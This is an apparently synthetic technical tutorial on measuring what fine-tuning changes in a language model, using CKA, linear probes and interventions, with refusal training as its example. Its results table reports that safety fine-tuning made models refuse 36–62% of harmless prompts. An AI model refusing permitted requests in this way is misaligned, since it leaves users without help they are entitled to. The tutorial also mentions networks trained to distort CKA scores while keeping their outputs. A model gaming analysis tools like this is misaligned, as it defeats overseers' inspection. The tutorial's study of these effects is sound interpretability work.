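# Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning with centered kernel alignment and linear probes, and testing what drives its behaviour

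## What is being compared when a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that already has general abilities. A developer takes a language model that can continue almost any text, gives it a comparatively small set of examples of some wanted behaviour, such as answering questions or declining dangerous requests, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) until the behaviour appears. The result is two networks of the same design, the base model and the fine-tuned model. Their outputs can be compared by giving both the same prompt, but comparing their internal activity takes other tools. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, gives a score from 0 to 1 for how alike the internal activity of two networks is over a set of inputs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that an analyst trains to predict a property of the input from that activity.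 Neither measurement alone can explain the new behaviour.

### Layers, components and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a medium-sized model. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention heads carry information between token positions, so the vector at the end of a request can reflect a word near its start. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately.

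A component computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. The running sum of these updates is the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of such models, write the stream after layer $L$ as

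$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, $a_k$ the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of that layer's MLP block. (They leave out some rescaling steps.) Because the sum has a separate term for each component, an analyst can delete one term or swap it for another. The terms are not independent, though. Later components take the sum so far as their input, so a change to an early term alters the later ones too.

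Activations are the numbers that a layer or component produces for a given input. To compare two models, an analyst runs the same inputs through both and stacks each model's activations at one layer into a matrix with one row per input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call this matrix the layer's representation in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. With 1,000 prompts and a layer width of 4,096, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. A prompt has many tokens, so the analyst must also pick a token position, often the last one before the answer begins. Corresponding rows in the two matrices should come from the same text and position.

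Engineers chose the division into heads and blocks when they designed the architecture. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that a trained network may not divide its work the same way, because a single head can respond to several unrelated things and one representation may span several layers. Describing a pathway, meaning a chain of components and connections through which an input affects the output, therefore involves choosing a level of detail, and a more detailed description may exist.

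### What fine-tuning alters

In full fine-tuning every weight is free to move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The reduction in trainable weights depends on the rank, the shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that width has 16,777,216 weights, while $B$ and $A$ together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the fine-tuned model starts out identical to the base model.

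Training only a few weights can still change a model's activations substantially. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention weights and froze the MLP blocks, but a frozen MLP block downstream of an altered attention head receives a different input and so produces a different output. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning will therefore show changes both in the components that training altered and in components downstream of them.

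The fine-tuning method can also affect behaviour. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied eight models that already refused harmful requests and found that full fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal more than LoRA did on the same model.

Neither method changes the number or width of the layers, so layer 12 of the base model corresponds to layer 12 of the fine-tuned model.

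### A model trained to refuse

Suppose an analyst has a base model that answers most harmful requests and a version fine-tuned to refuse them, and wants to know what produces the new refusals. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, built such pairs from three base models of eight or nine billion weights. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, they used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. They then measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in plain and disguised forms. They also measured how often each model refused 250 prompts from XSTest that look dangerous but are harmless.

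| Base model | Harmful answers, before → after | Refusals of harmless prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5% → 34.3% | 6.0% → 59.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1% → 31.0% | 0.4% → 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 7.4% | 17.2% → 62.4% |

The "new refusals" clearly include many that nobody wanted. The base models also had some tendency to refuse before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B, for example, already refused about one in six of the harmless prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the refusal mechanism in models without instruction training as much weaker rather than absent. Fine-tuning may have strengthened an existing mechanism, built a new one, or both.

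An analyst has good reason to train the pair rather than download it. Companies often release a base model alongside an instruction-tuned version, but *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out that they do not disclose the training data and procedure behind the models it examined, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the training changed the refusals. "Base" is also a relative term. In the study of harmless fine-tuning above, the starting checkpoint already refused, and the behaviour to explain was a loss of refusal.

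### Putting a number on refusal

At the last layer, a transformer converts the vector at the current position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. This difference is a convenient behavioural metric, meaning a single number that represents the behaviour under study.

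In an invented example, the base model responds to a harmful request by giving "Sorry" a logit of 1.0 and "Sure" a logit of 4.0. The metric, "Sorry" minus "Sure", is −3.0, which makes "Sure" about 20 times as probable. The fine-tuned model gives them logits of 5.5 and 3.0, so the metric is +2.5 and "Sorry" is about 12 times as probable. Fine-tuning has raised the metric by 5.5. The analyst then replaces the output of one MLP block in the fine-tuned model with the output of the same block in the base model, on the same prompt, and the metric falls from 2.5 to 0.3. The replacement has undone 2.2 of the 5.5 points, or 40 per cent. A count of refusals would not show this change, because "Sorry" is still more likely than "Sure".

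A score based on only two words is a weak proxy for refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, combine the logits of many refusal tokens and subtract the combined logits of many compliance tokens. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of the phrase "I can't" and checks it against labelled responses. When one refused and one answered prompt were picked at random, this score was higher for the refused prompt about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is useful but far from perfect. One difficulty, according to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is that a refusal spans several tokens, while many methods for locating important components work on only one.

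The alternative is to let the model write its full response and search it for phrases such as "I cannot", as *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) does. This catches explicit refusals but gives little information about half-compliant answers. It can also be noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one fine-tuned Gemma model twice under matched settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. It makes sense to use the logit metric for fine measurements and full responses to check that the metric still tracks what the model does.

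### Four questions about the new refusals

"What did fine-tuning do?" can mean at least four things here:

1. How much did the activations change?
2. What can a classifier read from them?
3. Which pathway produces refusals in the fine-tuned model?
4. Which of the changes made by fine-tuning produced the difference in behaviour between the two models?

CKA measures how much fine-tuning changes a model's representations at each layer, under one definition of similarity. Klabunde and colleagues note that when two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer alone explains the difference. CKA does not separate changes that concern refusal from other changes, and there may be many others. Four fifths of the supervised training prompts in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment were ordinary instructions, so the activations could shift a good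 deal because the model had learned to answer in a certain style.

Linear probes test what can be read from a model's activations, which can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Probes could already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base models, and further training brought no systematic improvement. However, the MLP blocks' net contribution to the refusal score, measured as the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, grew in all 18 pairs. An analyst who probed only the fine-tuned model would find harmfulness easy to decode and might wrongly credit the new refusals to a new ability to recognise harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that a probe trained before fine-tuning still separated harmful requests in every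 fine-tuned model, including those whose refusals had weakened, when it read activations at the request itself.

CKA and probes supply observational evidence, since the analyst records the model as it runs and notes which things vary together. Interventional evidence comes from changing something on purpose, holding the rest fixed, and measuring what follows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question make this distinction formal. For example, an analyst might observe that activations in layer 20 differ between refused and answered prompts, then intervene by overwriting them with the base model's activations to see if the refusals stop. Only interventions can settle which pathway produces the refusals and which of fine-tuning's changes made the difference.

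Fine-tuning is an intervention, with the base model as the control. If the analyst ran the training and changed nothing else, comparing the two models' outputs shows that the training as a whole caused the new refusals. It does not show which of the resulting changes to the network caused them.

Finding the components that a behaviour depends on does not show which components fine-tuning changed. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the models to produce a special refusal token on one of the two tasks. By moving activations from one run into another, they found that refusal depended on the components that had mattered most for the copying tasks before fine-tuning. This shows that those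 components are part of the refusal pathway, but it does not prove that fine-tuning altered them. The change that causes refusal could be in a later component that now responds differently to the same signal.

Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction with induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Removing such a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that point in training, but not that the head's formation gave the model its ability to learn from context. To test that, earlier researchers changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The equivalent test for refusal is to repeat the fine-tuning with a chosen part of the network frozen at its base weights and see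 whether the refusals still appear.

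## Computing CKA between the two models

Comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version tend to start with a similarity score for each layer, because computing one takes less compute than repeating the fine-tuning run with parts of the network frozen. CKA measures how closely the similarities between prompts in one model's representations match those in the other's. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but the score also depends on choices made before the calculation.

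### Choosing inputs, layers and tokens

A CKA score compares two models on a particular set of inputs, and may differ on another set. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) wanted to know whether training on a narrow task had disturbed a model's representations in general, so they used random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the task. Someone studying refusal would learn little from Wikipedia alone. A more useful set pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and wording, so that the inputs include the distinction relevant to refusal. A separate score on ordinary prompts helps show whether the change extends beyond these requests.

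Both models must receive identical tokens. Instruction-tuned models usually expect a template around the user's message, with markers for the start and end of each turn. If only the fine-tuned model gets the template, some of the measured difference comes from the template.

Activations must also be recorded at the same point in both models. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. They found that in an image network with residual connections, activations taken just after a block's output was added to the running sum were similar across layers, while activations from inside the blocks were not. For a transformer, the usual choice is the residual stream at the end of each layer.

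An analyst can average activations over all tokens instead of using only the last one, as *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) does. Averaging dilutes a change that affects only the last few positions. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses token-level activations, which gives many more rows, but rows from the same prompt are not independent.

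CKA scores can be misleading at the start of the network if the activations always come from the same token. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) compared each layer's input with its output at a special token that opens every text. Before the first layer, that token has the same vector in every text, so subtracting the average leaves only zeros, and the first layer's score came out near zero. Chat prompts that always end in the same marker would cause the same problem, so the plot should start after the first layer.

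### From pairwise similarities to a score

Let $X$ be the base model's representation at one layer, with $n$ rows (one per prompt) and $p$ columns, and let $Y$ be the fine-tuned model's. The analyst first centres the columns of $X$ and $Y$ by subtracting each column's mean from its entries.

The next step takes the dot product of every pair of rows within each model. The results form two $n \times n$ tables, called Gram matrices:

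$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is large when prompts $i$ and $j$ have long vectors that point in similar directions in the base model. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which statisticians proposed in 2005 for testing whether two sets of variables are independent, multiplies corresponding entries of the two tables and adds up the products:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

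Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $H$ is the centring matrix, which has no effect if the columns already have mean zero. With dot products as the measure of similarity, HSIC equals the sum of the squared covariances between each column of $X$ and each column of $Y$.

HSIC grows when the activations get larger, even if their pattern stays the same. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the value each model gets when compared with itself. If $\eta_{KL}$ stands for the HSIC of $K$ and $L$, the score is

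$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\eta_{KL}}{\sqrt{\eta_{KK}\,\eta_{LL}}} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the right-hand form assumes centred columns. If we write each centred Gram matrix as a list of $n^2$ numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when one list is a multiple of the other, and 0 when no column of $X$ covaries with any column of $Y$.

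The two forms give the same number but need different amounts of computation and memory. With 500 prompts and a width of 4,096, a Gram matrix has 250,000 entries and $X^\top X$ has almost 17 million, so the Gram form needs less. With hundreds of thousands of token rows, the $X^\top X$ form needs less. Scores for fine-tuned models are often close to 1, where rounding errors can matter, and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* uses 64-bit arithmetic throughout.

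This version is linear CKA, which is the same quantity as the RV coefficient that statisticians introduced in 1976. Other versions replace the dot product with a different similarity function, or kernel, such as one that falls off with distance. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of kernel made little difference in most of their experiments.

### Why a few directions can decide the score

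The columns of $X$ usually vary together, so it helps to break the representation into independent patterns. Each eigenvector $u_i$ of the centred matrix $K$ is a pattern over the prompts, with one number per prompt, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how much of the variance in the activations follows that pattern. Writing $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $L$, the score becomes

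$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Each term measures how well a pattern in the base model matches a pattern in the fine-tuned model, weighted by the product of their eigenvalues. So if one shared pattern has nine times the variance of another in both models, it counts 81 times as much.

Four prompts are enough to show the effect. Consider three patterns over them:

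$$a=(1,1,-1,-1),\quad b=(1,-1,1,-1),\quad c=(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Suppose $a$ separates English prompts from French ones, $b$ harmful from harmless, and $c$ some other grouping. Each pattern sums to zero, so the columns are already centred, and the dot product of any two different patterns is zero. Let the base model's representation have two columns, $3a$ and $b$. The eigenvalues of its Gram matrix are 36 and 4.

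If fine-tuning replaces $b$ with $c$, the language pattern stays the same and contributes 36 × 36 = 1,296 to the numerator, while $b$ and $c$ contribute nothing. The denominator is 36² + 4² = 1,312, so CKA is 1,296/1,312, or 0.988. By this measure the two models are almost identical, but no linear classifier could separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones after fine-tuning.

If fine-tuning replaces $3a$ with $3c$, only $b$ is unchanged. The numerator is 4 × 4 = 16 and CKA falls to 0.012, although harmfulness is exactly as easy to read as before. An analyst interested in refusal would draw the wrong conclusion from both scores. The same weighting makes CKA sensitive to a few inputs with unusually large activations.

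### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues chose this weighting deliberately. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the main alternative at the time, finds the combinations of columns in the two representations that correlate most strongly. In its basic form, it ignores how much variance each combination carries, and its score stays the same after any invertible linear change to the activations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between representations whose rank equals the number of inputs. A layer can reach that rank whenever it has at least as many columns as there are inputs, so such a measure would be useless with 500 prompts and 4,096 columns.

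They also trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy. A good similarity measure should pick the layer at the same depth.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| HSIC without the normalisation | 22.2% |
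| Five CCA variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

Guessing would succeed about one time in ten, so the CCA variants were either only slightly better than chance or worse than it. The gap was much smaller when Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformer encoders. Every measure passed, and a nonlinear version of CKA and one of the CCA variants did slightly better than the rest.

This is good evidence that CKA detects something that separately trained networks have in common. It is less relevant to fine-tuning, where the analyst already knows which layers correspond and wants to know how much each one changed. The test doesn't show whether a fall in CKA from 0.99 to 0.95 is large or small.

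### How the number of inputs inflates the score

CKA can be high for two representations that have nothing to do with each other. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for matrices of random numbers. When both matrices have $p$ columns and $n$ rows, it comes to about

$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

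With 4,096 columns, this value is 0.89 for 500 prompts, 0.80 for 1,000, and 0.29 for 10,000. It doesn't drop to 0.04 until there are around 100,000 prompts.

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. A diagonal entry is the dot product of a prompt's activation vector with itself, which is positive in any model. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries are small by comparison. Both Gram matrices are then close to a constant times the identity matrix, which makes them similar.

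The same bias affects related representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that when two Gaussian representations share part of their signal, the ordinary estimate approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, whatever the true value. In their setting, with 4,096 columns and 500 prompts, a true CKA of 0.5 would be estimated at about 0.945, so a fine-tuned model that had changed a great deal would appear to have barely changed.

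Real activations tend to have a lower chance level than random numbers, because their variance is not spread evenly over all the columns. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, find that the chance level grows with a layer's effective dimension rather than its raw width. A common measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. It equals the number of columns when independent columns all have the same variance, and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. The base representation in the four-prompt example has two columns but a participation ratio of only 1.22. The chance level can therefore be very low. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two layers of a robot-control model and got a CKA of 0.79 with the rows correctly paired and 0.02 after shuffling them. Other layers may have a higher chance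 level, so an analyst has to measure it.

### Correcting the estimate

The standard remedy removes the diagonals. Let $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ be the Gram matrices with their diagonal entries set to zero. An unbiased estimator of HSIC is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top \mathring K\mathring L\,\mathbf 1\right]$$

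The second and third terms do the centring without reintroducing the diagonal. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in place of HSIC in both the numerator and the denominator.

Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA on a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix paired with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They also compared image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was almost as high for shuffled scans as for correctly ordered ones, while debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled scans and had a small positive value for the correct order.

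Debiased CKA can be negative, and it is noisy with few inputs. On the four-prompt example it gives 0.979 for the first change and −0.664 for the second. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that it is not perfectly unbiased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. They also show that the score tends to be too low when experimenters record only a sample of the neurons. This is a serious problem in neuroscience, but anyone with access to a language model can avoid it by keeping every column.

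Shuffling is an alternative that works for any similarity measure. The analyst keeps $X$ as it is, puts the rows of $Y$ in random order, computes the score, and repeats this many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles and took as their threshold $\tau$ the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order, counting the real score among them. They then rescaled the observed score $s$ so that chance becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

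$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If the threshold is 0.89, an observed score of 0.945 becomes 0.5, the true value in the Gaussian case above. Unlike a comparison with random matrices, shuffling keeps the real activations and their effective dimension, but it assumes that the rows are interchangeable. If several rows come from one prompt, the test will overstate the evidence unless the analyst shuffles whole prompts.

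### Baselines and the plot by layer

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so a CKA score above chance is easy to reach. A more useful baseline is close to the maximum of 1 and shows how far the score falls for reasons unrelated to refusal.

One control is to repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and compute CKA between the resulting models. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* uses a similar baseline. It plots 1 − CKA at each layer for models trained with two different objectives, alongside the 1 − CKA from seed noise. Only the gap between the curves counts as an effect of the objective. For refusal, a second control would be a model fine-tuned on the same ordinary instructions without the safety prompts.

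The plot has layers on the horizontal axis, with one point per layer for each comparison. For models of different depths, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* divides each layer number by the model's total number of layers so that the curves line up.

Comparing each layer only with its counterpart also avoids a bias that Gröger and colleagues describe. Many studies of unrelated networks score every pair of layers and report the highest value, which rises with the number of pairs even when there is no real similarity. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs but only 32 pairs of corresponding layers. Picking the layer with the lowest score is still a selection, so that score should be compared with the lowest score from each seed run before the layer is treated as special. Its low score may also come from changes to earlier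 layers.

### What CKA leaves out, and when to use something else

Rotating or reflecting all the activations, multiplying them by a constant, or adding the same vector to every row does not change CKA. Ignoring rotation makes sense for networks trained separately, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary and column 17 of one has no connection with column 17 of the other. Reordering columns is a special case of rotation and reflection, and a measure that penalised it would show differences in every comparison of such networks.

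A base model and its fine-tuned version share the same axes. Column 17 of the residual stream is the same column in both, and the later layers start fine-tuning with weights that use it in a particular way. Rotating the activations without adjusting those weights would wreck the output. Klabunde and colleagues make the general point that rotated representations should not be treated as equivalent when their axes already have a fixed meaning. A CKA of 1 shows only that any change to a layer's representation was a rotation, reflection, rescaling or uniform shift, although *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* interprets it as showing that fine-tuning left the representation unchanged.

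Because $X$ and $Y$ share the same columns, the analyst can also compare them directly with simpler measures. The cosine similarity between a prompt's vectors in the base and fine-tuned models gives one number per prompt, which the analyst can use to check whether the vectors for harmful prompts moved more than those for harmless ones. The difference norm $\lVert X-Y\rVert_F$ measures the total distance moved, and dividing it by $\lVert X\rVert_F$ makes layers comparable. Shenfeld and colleagues used both direct distances of this kind and a variant of CKA.

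Orthogonal Procrustes distance first finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings the two representations closest together, and then measures what remains:

$$\min_Q \lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F$$

The distance ignores rotation, as CKA does, but it is sensitive to changes of scale and, if the analyst skips the centring, to uniform shifts. The calculation also gives $Q$, from which the analyst can see how much rotation the best match needed. If $Q$ is close to the identity matrix, each shared column in one model still corresponds to the same column in the other.

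The four-prompt example shows how the measures differ. It again starts from the base representation with columns $3a$ and $b$. The last two columns of the table give distances as a fraction of the base representation's norm, without centring.

| Change made by fine-tuning | CKA | Mean cosine | Difference norm | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ becomes $c$ | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
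| $3a$ becomes $3c$ | 0.012 | 0.10 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| The two columns swap places | 1 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Every activation doubles | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The first column rises by 3 for every prompt | 1 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last row matters for refusal. If fine-tuning shifted every prompt's activations in the same direction, towards refusing, the model would refuse more requests, both harmless and harmful, but CKA would stay at 1.

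Direct measures also have weaknesses. If all the vectors in both models contain the same large constant part, every cosine is close to 1 whatever else has changed, so cosines are worth computing both with and without centring. The difference norm can also overstate a change. Long training could in principle rotate the activations at one layer and adjust the next layer's weights to match, leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. The full rotation would show up in the difference norm but would not affect CKA.

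Another family of measures uses only the fraction of each prompt's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models share. For unrelated representations, the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. With ten neighbours and 500 prompts that is 0.02, regardless of the layer's width. The drawback, which Shi and colleagues analyse, is that the overlap depends on how densely the prompts fill the space. Adding prompts while keeping $k$ fixed restricts the comparison to shorter distances, which can by itself lower the overlap. Keeping $k/n$ constant largely avoided this in their experiments.

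For a base model and its fine-tuned version, it makes sense to plot debiased CKA and the relative difference norm together. Where CKA is near 1 but the difference norm is large, the Procrustes fit and the column means can show whether a rotation, rescaling or uniform shift accounts for the difference.

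## How a CKA score misleads

Debiasing corrects the inflation that comes from using too few prompts. One unusual prompt can still make a debiased score collapse, and the score can stay close to 1 after a layer has lost much of the information a probe could read from it. The score also depends a good deal on which prompts the analyst chose.

### One input can pull the score down

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when two representations are identical except that some rows of one have moved. The simplest case is a single row. Let the centred matrix $X$ hold $n$ inputs in $d$ uncorrelated dimensions, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $Y$ be a copy in which input $m$ has moved a distance $c$ in some direction. Once $c$ is very large, that input accounts for nearly all the variance in $Y$,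 whose centred Gram matrix is close to

$$L \approx c^2\,ww^\top, \qquad w = e_m - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf 1$$

where $e_m$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position $m$. In the formula for CKA the factor $c^2$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{w^\top K w}{\lVert K\rVert_F\; w^\top w}$$

Because the columns of $X$ sum to zero, $w^\top K w$ is the squared length of input $m$'s original vector, which for a typical input is $d\sigma^2$. The Gram matrix $K$ has $d$ eigenvalues of $n\sigma^2$ each, so its norm is $n\sigma^2\sqrt d$. The last factor, $w^\top w$, is $(n-1)/n$. Together they give

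$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{\sqrt d}{n-1} \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{n}$$

With 100 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is 0.01, even though the other 999 inputs are unchanged. When the variances are unequal, the participation ratio replaces $d$.

The general theorem covers a whole group of inputs moving together. If a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs, the set $S$, stays put and the rest move far away, then

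$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar x_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average vector of the inputs that stayed, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ the average squared length of all the vectors in $X$, and PR the participation ratio. For a prompt set that is half harmful and half harmless, the middle factor is the share of the base model's variance that lies between the two group averages. If that share is 2 per cent and the participation ratio is 20, moving all the harmful prompts far enough in one direction takes CKA to 0.09. Moving every prompt the same way would have left it at 1.

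Such a move need not affect how well a linear classifier separates the groups. If the move is at right angles to the direction the classifier uses, the same boundary still works, with the same margin. Davari and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images, found the boundaries that best separated the classes, and moved one class without crossing any of them. CKA soon fell to about zero, while the same linear classifier could sort over 90 per cent of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much farther.

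The researchers made those moves by hand, but in another experiment they used training to change the scores. They continued training a network to keep its original outputs while matching a target CKA map, the grid of scores between every pair of its layers. The targets included drawings of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The trained maps closely resembled the drawings, and accuracy went from 85.9 per cent to between 85.3 and 85.7. In a network trained to make all its layers look alike, part of one class had moved far from everything else, which is the move the theorem describes. Accuracy fell further in a small vision transformer, from 88.7 to 85.2 per cent, when all its scores were forced down.

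Language models can have low CKA with one another and still behave alike. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes models trained both to predict text and to have low CKA with one another. They reached low CKA, but their outputs remained very similar, as did the gradients of their prediction loss (the directions in which further training would push them). *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) describes one way to get this result. A network can keep the original solution in a few dimensions and fill the rest with activity the task does not need, which can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

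Ordinary fine-tuning does not reward a model for manipulating CKA, and Davari and colleagues say that the transformations they studied may never occur in many applications. They worry more about downloaded models whose training only the developer controlled. But dominant inputs also arise without manipulation. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced long runs of near-identical layers in large image networks to a small group of images that shared simple visual statistics. The group could differ between training seeds.

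### Extreme activations that both models share

Suppose instead that the same input has a very large vector in both models. As that vector grows in both, the two centred Gram matrices approach multiples of $ww^\top$, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of how the models represent the other inputs. The table gives approximate ordinary CKA values for 1,000 inputs and 100 equal-variance dimensions, with distance in multiples of a typical vector's length.

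| Distance the input has moved | Models otherwise identical, input moved in one | Models otherwise unrelated, input moved in both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Debiased CKA is less affected by a single extreme input, because it leaves out the diagonal, which contains that input's squared length. It would stay near zero in the right-hand column and would still fall in the middle column, but more slowly, to about 0.6 at a distance of 30. Debiasing no longer protects against the problem when two or more inputs share the extreme vector, because their similarity to each other is off the diagonal.

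Vectors this long are common in language models. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025) studied models with 410 million to 120 billion weights and found that the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers. They proved that one such token must give the matrix of token activations a single dominant direction. When they removed the MLP contribution that produced the long vector in an eight-billion-weight Llama model, the dominance disappeared. They did not compute CKA, but when a single direction dominates, the CKA score depends only on that direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that the first token's vector becomes nearly the same for every text once a particular layer has amplified it.

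*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) compared Llama 2 and Mistral models before and after instruction tuning and found that the extreme values stayed largely the same in size and position. The base and fine-tuned models would therefore share these values, which raises their CKA score. In Mixtral-8x7B, however, the extreme activations on the newline token disappeared after fine-tuning, so a token-level comparison of the two versions could understate their similarity.

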